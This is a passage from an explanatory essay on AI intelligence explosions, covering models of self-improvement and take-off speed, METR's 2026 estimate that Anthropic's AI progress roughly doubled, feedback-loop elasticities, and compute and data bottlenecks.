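He illustrates this with two extreme cases. In one, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A, so A soon becomes too large to write down. But the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. In the other, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01, which is only slightly shorter, and adds 1/n to A. These lengths add up to a finite total, while the gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity.

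In the second case, if the first round takes a year, the total time is about 100.6 years. A rises by only about ten in the first decade and has gained roughly 500 by year 100, seven months before it becomes infinite. The first case would be far more worrying to live through, so whether growth has an asymptote doesn't determine whether it is fast enough to matter.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

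The clearest example of a shrinking generation time goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's simplified version, AI researchers design computer chips and also run on them. Their first doubling of computing speed takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4

The speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. It only ever doubles, so all of the acceleration comes from shortening the rounds.

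In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) used a pair of continuous equations instead. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that the rate of this decline was proportional to the size of the computer science community, including AI. He then calculated how long it would take to reach what he called the "infinity point" at different levels of spending on AI. If a year's spending, at the starting price, buys as much computing power as the whole human community has, it takes 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51, so cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

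Solomonoff expected his equations to break down before they reached infinity, and thought the weak point was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Past price drops had depended on radically new technologies, such as transistors and integrated circuits. He foresaw enough new ones for several more orders of magnitude of progress, but beyond those he had only faith based on past performance. He still expected a growth factor of at least 100 over the 11 years.

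The example changes completely if each doubling has a minimum length, such as the three months a factory might need to produce new chips.

| Years from the start | Speed with no floor | Speed with a three-month floor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 3.875 | 32 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | No value | 512 |

For 3.75 years the two columns are identical, so someone measuring only speed could not tell which case they were in. After that, the version with the floor settles into exponential growth of sixteenfold a year. The floor prevents the singularity, but that rate of progress would still be unprecedented in the history of computing.

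Li and colleagues reach a similar result by a different route. In their equations, a fixed delay between making an improvement and using it, however short, prevents the asymptote and leaves doubly exponential growth. If the delay were only a day, this growth would probably look much like a singularity until very near the end.

### Phases and ceilings

Ord thinks there is likely a minimum time for each generation of self-improvement. AI can redesign its own scaffold (the software around the model) in seconds, but the gains are limited if the model itself doesn't change. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology takes decades. AI might shorten all of these times substantially, but each probably has some minimum.

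If each round multiplies A by a constant factor, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases:

- At first people do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate climbs. This is the only phase in which growth is faster than exponential.
- The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
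- Finally A approaches a ceiling, and the curve flattens into an S.

If each round instead added only a fixed amount, growth would be linear once the rounds stopped getting shorter.

Ord lists several ceilings that might stop self-improvement before it reached the limits of intelligence itself, where people often assume it would end. Silicon chips or neural networks might reach their best possible design, even if other technologies could do far more. The training data might lack knowledge that people never write down. A system might also become so large and complicated that further changes did as much harm as good, which would leave it well short of any optimum. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could lose an unfair game.

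Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at different levels. If the type of chip or the available data set the ceiling, a project that started with different chips or data could end up with a much more or much less capable system. Genewein and colleagues think that such frictions usually slow growth long before a singularity, but say that nobody knows where they would set in for AI research.

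Jones's model can't produce a ceiling by itself. With a constant β, ideas get steadily harder to find but never run out, so A keeps rising forever. To get an S-curve, a modeller has to add a term that starts small and eventually cancels the growth, or let the exponent fall as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues expect the exponent to fall, so an acceleration that sustains itself today might not do so later.

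Ord told Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that he thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion. He doesn't find this very reassuring, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the same dangers.

### What a rising growth rate shows

Suppose that some measure of AI ability, A, grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the exponent r is fixed, the rising growth rate means that r is above 1 and A is heading for a vertical asymptote. Ord points out that this doesn't follow if r can change. If the monthly growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points each month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), where t is in months. A then increases more than a thousandfold in the first year but never becomes infinite.

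Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months are evidence against a simple hyperbola. When r is fixed and above 1, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before the asymptote. If the rate doubles from 10% in month one to 20% in month two, half the remaining time has passed, so the asymptote is at month three. A rate of 30% in month three rules that out. Real measurements are far too noisy for such an exact test, though, and the exponent may change.

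Whether growth reaches an asymptote depends on what happens at every level of A, including levels that no system has reached. Strong growth later can make up for weak growth now, and a floor or a ceiling can end strong growth. Ord considers an exponent measured above 1 over some range to be limited evidence for an explosion. The early part of his second phase would produce the same rising rates as the approach to a true singularity.

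The choice of scale matters less for claims about an asymptote than for most claims about AI progress. People using different scales can disagree about whether progress is exponential, but if a measure of progress, A, becomes infinite on a certain date, log A does too, so they would agree about the asymptote, if there were one.

Even the simpler task of telling acceleration from steady exponential growth takes a while. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every useful idea as it arrives and already knows the starting rate and how much each idea would speed up the next. If each idea improved AI by 10%, their formula implies that this observer would need about thirty ideas to decide with a 5% chance of error. With the illustrative figures from Chan and colleagues, this would take about eleven months, and the model would reach infinity at around month seventeen. Real observers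 see model releases and papers, often late, and don't know the starting rate or the speedup per idea in advance.

Ord therefore wants AI companies to report how long their rounds of improvement take, especially for the main training run and for reinforcement learning. These times can't prove that an asymptote is coming either, but if they stopped falling, growth would no longer be heading towards one, whatever the monthly figures were.

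## How much is AI speeding up its own development now?

In October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI was probably the main reason. This estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic has kept most of the best evidence secret. Even if it is right, it doesn't show that progress will keep speeding up by itself.

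### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR studied whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it. Its staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people.

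METR got most of the data it asked Anthropic for. METR's own summary, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about fifteen employees. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and the company withheld a few items as too sensitive. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

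In return, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose only that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, said that many of its conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". His reason is fair, because publishing ways to speed up progress would worsen the problem METR was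 studying. But the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points.

### Where the factor of two comes from

The main public evidence is a graph of how Anthropic's models score on AECI, the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

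Unreleased models matter a lot to this question. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7 in the documentation for the model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. According to thezvi, someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace changed only once, with a jump at Claude Mythos.

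The confidence interval covers only the noise within one method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the drop. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would suggest that part of the acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would suggest that this part is real.

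METR's overall estimate is less precise than the graph. It says the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists some of METR's reasons why the comparison could mislead. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look good by comparison.

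### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this means that Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, and that the help multiplies its speed by about 1.7. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the same sum gives a multiplier of between 1.2 and 2.1. (This is arithmetic from METR's figures, not a result it reports.)

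The public part of the argument that AI caused the acceleration consists largely of ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that a burst of hiring, a store of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. What employees told METR is consistent with AI having doubled the pace, but they described AI mainly as an assistant rather than an independent researcher.

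Ruling out other explanations is a weak method when most of the evidence is hidden, and progress has recently sped up for another reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. Evidently a new way of training can speed up progress for some time without AI doing the research. METR may have seen data that rule this out for 2026, but the 80% figure deserves less confidence than the 1.9 figure.

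The exact size of the speedup matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets an early-warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, revised the threshold, and the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2".

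Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but thinks they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

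### Why the companies' own figures are weak evidence

The most dramatic figure in METR's study comes from informal polls on the company's Slack chat. Employees with access to the best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR hardly uses this figure and treats it as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

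A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be true. Suppose AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and no faster at the rest, such as waiting for experiments. A job that took 100 hours would then take 45 + 55/12, or about 50 hours.

People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced software developers choose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each one. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Self-reports can therefore get even the direction of the effect wrong. The trial doesn't show how useful AI was by late 2026, because it included few developers and the tools they used are long out of date.

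METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why METR doesn't trust the results. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These were probably the people it helped most, so their absence would make AI look less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure time properly for developers who ran several agents at once.

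Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, on one straightforward reading, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up for employees who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The author considers a gain of that size very unlikely. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, among other things.

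Companies can avoid the problem of opinion by counting things, but the counts have problems of their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, then warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity and not quality. Tom's Hardware gives several more of the company's figures:

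- Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software.
- On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.
- In a test of making training code run faster, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026.

The last of these is the most impressive, since a computer can time the code. But it covers one narrow skill with a clear score, and speeding up training code 52-fold on a test is very different from speeding up research by that much. Anthropic published these unaudited figures days after filing to sell shares to the public. A company at that point benefits from appearing far ahead, which may explain some of the emphasis, although the August risk report erred in the other direction.

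OpenAI says that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. This is evidence that its researchers find the models useful, because the same chips could have run experiments. But it doesn't show how much the models help the research. The share of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete is more informative, because it also takes into account the tasks they fail.

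### A test for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues offer a way to assess whether AI's help is strong enough for progress to keep speeding up. Their paper appeared on 15 September, so it doesn't use METR's findings, although its lead author works at METR.

They use elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If having 1% more researchers makes discoveries come 0.5% faster, the elasticity of discovery with respect to researchers is 0.5.

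The feedback runs in a circle. More research effort produces more efficient algorithms, these produce more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. Each of the three links has a strength, and the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The second and third strengths are elasticities. The first strength combines two elasticities, the effect of research effort on discovery and the extent to which past discoveries make new ones harder. The strengths can be multiplied because a change passes through each link in turn. If a 1% gain in efficiency leads, after one pass through the loop, to a further gain of more than 1%, the gain after that is larger still.

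The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be tripling each year, so the return is 1. This means that research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

They use a value of 6.5 for the response of capability to efficiency. Because they define capability as e^ECI, where ECI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, multiplying efficiency by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to the index, and doubling efficiency adds about 4.5. The 6.5 figure comes from how scores have risen with training compute, assuming that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

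The response of research effort to capability is the hardest to estimate, and they have almost no direct evidence for it. They start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI sped up engineering at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is right, each point was worth about 9%, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The value is therefore 0.09, and

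1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.585

A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which raises research effort by about 50%. That is well below the 100% increase needed to keep up the pace, so progress would slow without more people or chips. To sustain the pace, each point would have to add about 15% to research effort.

The result is sensitive to its inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list a published estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold. With that estimate, the return to research is ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the product rises above 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculated only the first row of the table below. The other rows repeat their calculation, changing only the inputs named.

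| Assumption | Return to research | Effort per ECI point | Capability response | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 1 | 0.09 | 6.5 | 0.585 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 0.09 | 6.5 | 1.23 |
| The same, with research effort growing about 4.3-fold a year | 1.59 | 0.09 | 6.5 | 0.93 |
| First row, but staff are only twice as productive | 1 | 0.043 | 6.5 | 0.28 |

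The third row accounts for the rapid growth in the use of AI for research, based on the assumption that running AI models makes up a tenth of research spending and grows a hundredfold in a year, while everything else still triples. No company has published the real share. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and the last row uses the top of that range. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They add that even an accurate figure for people's productivity would overstate the effect, since research also needs compute.

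The 9% is also an average over a year and a half, and they expect the current value to be higher and rising. The Slack polls give some idea of how much this could matter. If staff really went from 6 times as productive to 12 times, research effort doubled. That would pass the 15% threshold if the newer model was less than about 4.5 points better than Mythos 5. The polls aren't reliable enough to depend on, but a proper measurement of the same comparison would be among the most useful numbers Anthropic could publish.

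### Why twice as fast isn't enough

METR's doubling doesn't count as self-sustaining acceleration because it is a single change of pace and it happened while outside inputs such as researchers and chips were growing quickly. Every year, staff numbers at the leading companies had been doubling or tripling, and training compute had been growing four- or fivefold.

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still double the speed of progress. Suppose that new researchers raise algorithmic efficiency by 1%. With Cunningham and colleagues' value of 0.585, the better AI that results adds another 0.585%, that gain adds 0.342%, and so on:

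1 + 0.585 + 0.342 + 0.200 + … = 2.41

In the long run, the loop makes progress about 2.4 times as fast as the outside inputs would have made it alone. A loop of 0.5 would make it exactly twice as fast. Take away the growth in people and chips, however, and each echo is smaller than the last, so progress fades. If the product were above 1, the echoes would get larger and the sum would have no limit. METR's estimate is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold, as well as with one that has just passed it. (The calculation assumes constant elasticities and enough time for the echoes to arrive, neither of which is guaranteed.)

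A single increase in speed isn't enough to distinguish a one-time speedup from a feedback loop that is getting stronger. If AI's help has raised Anthropic's rate of progress from, say, 15 points a year to 30 and the rate then stays at 30, progress is fast but steady. If the rate rises to 45 and then 70 while hiring and compute grow no faster than before, the loop is probably getting stronger. Even that wouldn't prove that AI could keep the acceleration going without any new inputs.

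The acceleration could also be short-lived. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of building a model, especially those that a program can check, than with others. Progress would slow once the remaining parts became the bottleneck, as Thorstad argues. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can only double its speed.

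However, the three-link condition leaves out money. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the models further. Cunningham and colleagues show that this wider loop can sustain an acceleration even when the research loop alone can't, though they expect it to work more slowly because chips and data centres take time to build.

### Is an explosion close?

People who think an explosion may be close rely mainly on METR's report and Anthropic's internal data. Thezvi emphasizes that METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. Several forecasters brought their dates forward after reading the report. METR itself is more cautious. It sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration, but it isn't confident in its final view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times as it learned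 more.

Some evidence on this side predates November. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its own models with human researchers on decisions in AI research. Mythos Preview's choice beat the human researcher's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This matters more than coding speed because many people expected choosing what to try next to stay human longer than any other part of research.

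Patel's estimate of how much an automated researcher could do in a week is based on how fast models run, and it assumes full automation. METR found that AI still mostly assists people, so full automation hasn't happened yet, but this finding isn't evidence for or against the estimate.

The best evidence against an imminent explosion comes from ordinary work inside AI companies. Naam points out that the length of the real research tasks OpenAI's agents can complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October than the popular forecasts predicted. He published in November, but the data cover the months before METR's report. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because, he says, it hasn't released anything as detailed as OpenAI has.

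Naam and METR could both be right. METR measured well-specified tasks at one company, and Naam is describing messier work at others. Models may be getting much better at problems that come with clear instructions and a score, while improving more slowly at the rest of a researcher's job. Cunningham and colleagues consider an acceleration in such narrow skills more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could still speed up AI research, because much of that research consists of improving a measurable number.

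They also list older reasons for doubt. Better algorithms may need ever more compute to show their benefits, and so may the extra experiments that AI researchers want to run. AI may make the easy improvements to algorithms first, leaving the harder ones. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may be progress in collecting data. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. METR's finding on bottlenecks weakens the technical objections for the coming year, at least at Anthropic, but the company redacted the reasoning behind it.

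The disagreement would narrow if Anthropic, like OpenAI, published the share of its researchers' real tasks that agents complete, broken down by how long the tasks would take a person. If those figures had also improved twice as fast since October 2025 as before, it would be hard to dismiss METR's result as a product of benchmarks.

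## How fast could a take-off be, and what could slow it?

A take-off is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Estimates of its length range from days to decades. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI researchers could keep improving software on the chips they already had, or would soon have to wait for experiments, training runs and new factories.

### Fast and slow

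Bostrom's 2014 book classifies take-offs by how long they last. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Governments could pass laws and correct their mistakes during a slow take-off, but few people outside the project building the AI would have time to react to a fast one.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measures take-off speed by economic growth instead. In a 2018 essay, he called a take-off slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast take-off, the first one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling.

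A "slow" take-off in Christiano's sense would still be extremely fast. For the world economy to double in four years, it would have to grow by about 19% a year. It has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. China's economy doubled roughly every seven years when it was growing at 10%. So in a slow take-off the world economy would grow nearly twice as fast as China's did during its boom, and then several times faster again.

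The two definitions can classify the same events differently. If a machine went from human level to far beyond it in a week, but factories then needed years to turn its ideas into products, Bostrom would call the take-off fast and Christiano might call it slow.

Even a tenfold acceleration would be hard to live through. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research nonprofit Forethought, imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

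### Three feedback loops

In a 2025 paper, "Three Types of Intelligence Explosion", Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought distinguished three ways AI could speed up its own development.

- **Software.** AI finds better algorithms, training data and scaffolds. A company can use many of these on its existing machines within days or weeks, though some improvements need a new training run.
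- **Chip design.** AI designs chips that do more calculation for the same money or energy. A factory then has to make and test the chips, and data centres have to install them, so a round takes many months at least.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the specialised machines that go in them. A round takes years, because someone has to put up buildings and equip them before the first chip comes out.

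Each loop is slower than the one before because more physical work separates the idea from its use.

The slower loops could still matter if the software loop faded. In a made-up example, each doubling of research effort produces 0.7 of a doubling in software efficiency and 0.5 of a doubling in chip performance. Neither gain alone would be enough to double research effort again. But efficiency and chip performance multiply, so together they give 1.2 doublings, which is more than the one needed. Progress would then accelerate over years, because chip-making would limit its pace.

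The loop that drives a take-off also affects who ends up with power. One company could go through a software explosion in its own data centres, perhaps in secret. An explosion that also used chip design and production would involve many firms and several countries. Davidson and his co-authors therefore expect a software explosion to concentrate power much more.

### Would AI researchers run out of compute?

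AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which uses compute. If a company suddenly had 1,000 times the research labour but the same chips, each researcher would have far less compute for experiments. Researchers could partly make up for this by designing experiments more carefully, dropping bad ideas before testing them, and using smaller models.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics to describe how far labour can stand in for compute:

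F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here K is research compute, L is research labour and F is the effective research effort they produce together. The weight γ sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The exponent ρ reflects how easily one can replace the other, and equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches 0 it becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb-Douglas case.

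Suppose the weights are equal, K and L both start at 1, and L then rises to 1,000 while K stays at 1.

| Case | ρ | σ | Calculation | Research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong complements | −1 | 0.5 | 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1,000) | About 2 times |
| Cobb-Douglas | 0 | 1 | √1,000 | About 32 times |
| Good substitutes | 0.5 | 2 | (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² | About 266 times |

If labour and compute are strong complements and compute has a weight of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double the effort. Lowering that weight to 0.1 would raise the cap to ten times the original effort. There is no cap in the other two cases.

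Whitfill and Wu show that when σ is below 1, a software-only explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology improves. But if that were true, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The likelihood of a software-only explosion therefore depends heavily on whether σ is above or below 1.

They tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will buy more compute per employee, and the increase will be larger if compute is a good replacement for people. With σ = 2, for example, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute should raise compute per employee by about 2%.

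When compute was counted in the ordinary way, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) was 2.58. With equal weights on the two, 1,000 times the labour and the same compute would yield about 330 times the research effort.

They also tried counting the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its leading models, because what works in a small model may not work in a huge one, so experiments have to grow as models do. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

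The estimates conflict because a unit of compute got much cheaper relative to wages, while the leading models grew so much that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages.

The data can't settle which version is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had almost no information on research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. I don't put much weight on either estimate.

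Running smaller experiments would ease the problem, but the gain would be one-off. If researchers could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. To keep an explosion going, they would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small models to large ones. Better algorithms don't automatically help either, because an algorithm that halves the computing power an experiment needs also lets the company train a leading model that is effectively twice as large. An experiment near the new size then needs as much computing power as before.

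### Data, training runs and construction

A shortage of training data would probably slow some kinds of progress much more than others. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for systems that already outperform them.

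In mathematics and coding, developers get round a lack of data with reinforcement learning. Parts of AI research suit the same method, since an agent can change a training program and quickly see whether it runs better. Biology depends more on slow and expensive real-world tests. So a lack of data might leave an AI superhuman at improving AI but not at medicine.

Cunningham and colleagues mention another reason data may not be the limit. Some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress has consisted of getting more out of the same data. If so, better algorithms would relieve the data shortage.

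Training runs are a simpler kind of delay. A leading model can take three months or more to train. At ten times today's pace, the field would make two and a half years' worth of progress in those three months, so the model would be badly out of date when it was ready.

Developers could respond by shortening the runs. If training became ten times as efficient, a 90-day run would take nine days. But a company that used the whole efficiency gain to finish sooner would not get a better model. Developers could also keep improving one model through reinforcement learning and better scaffolding instead of starting again. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these methods can improve a model. Ord shows that any fixed minimum on the length of a round would prevent infinite growth but still allow very fast growth.

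The need to build factories and power stations mainly limits the two hardware loops, but it also limits the growth in compute that has supported most progress so far. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated in March 2025 that the largest training runs could grow another 10,000-fold before they hit limits on power and other inputs. At the trend of 4.5-fold growth a year, that would take about six years. If algorithms also improved a thousandfold, the total gain would be ten-million-fold. Spread over a decade, this is about fivefold a year, compared with more than tenfold a year when the paper came out. On this projection, progress from these two sources would slow on average unless AI itself changed the trend.

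The same paper estimates that the total research effort of AI systems could grow at least 25-fold a year, because models become about ten times cheaper to run each year and companies have about 2.5 times as many chips to run them on. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The growth in AI research effort depends heavily on hardware. The paper links the tenfold fall in running costs to larger training runs as well as better algorithms, and the algorithms contribute only about threefold. If companies stopped getting more chips, most of the 25-fold growth would disappear.

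AI might eventually speed up construction as well. Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of industrial expansion, which could happen if robots built factories that made more robots. But existing factories would have to build the first large batch of robots, so this would probably begin much more slowly than a software explosion.

Physical equipment also limits how much extra thinking can achieve in the rest of science. Forethought models this with the Cobb-Douglas formula, giving cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 because about 70% of American research spending goes on labour. In this model, 1,000 times as much cognitive labour in the same laboratories would raise research effort about 126-fold, before allowing for duplicated work. If cognitive labour and laboratories were strong complements, with ρ = −1 and the same weights, the rise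 would be only 3.3-fold. Spending shares can't show which formula is right, so the prediction of a century of technological progress in under a decade rests partly on an assumption nobody has tested at anything like this scale.

Research tasks that AI can't do at all need not prevent an intelligence explosion if they disappear quickly enough. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen even though people always keep some share of the work.

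### How large might a software explosion be?

Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate this in a 2025 Forethought paper, "How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?" They started from the point when AI can do all AI research. The result depends mainly on how much this speeds up software progress at first, how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and how much improvement is possible before software reaches its limits. They chose a range of values for each and ran many simulations.

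They estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent overall pace, which came partly from more compute, although the simulated gains come from software alone. Three years is a little less than the time between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Another jump that large within a year would be extraordinary, but it wouldn't necessarily leave people as far behind as Good expected.

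The percentages are informed guesses. Nobody has seen AI research done without people, and the ranges Davidson and Houlden chose largely determine the answer. Their estimate is still more useful than a claim that an explosion is possible, because someone who disagrees can say which range they think is wrong.

In a paper published in September 2026, Chan and colleagues conclude that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and that an intelligence explosion could follow. The paper attracted attention partly because its more than twenty authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft.

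They first estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one test, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that took up to eight hours, so

10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20,000,000

This gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. The AI researchers would also still have to share the chips available for experiments.

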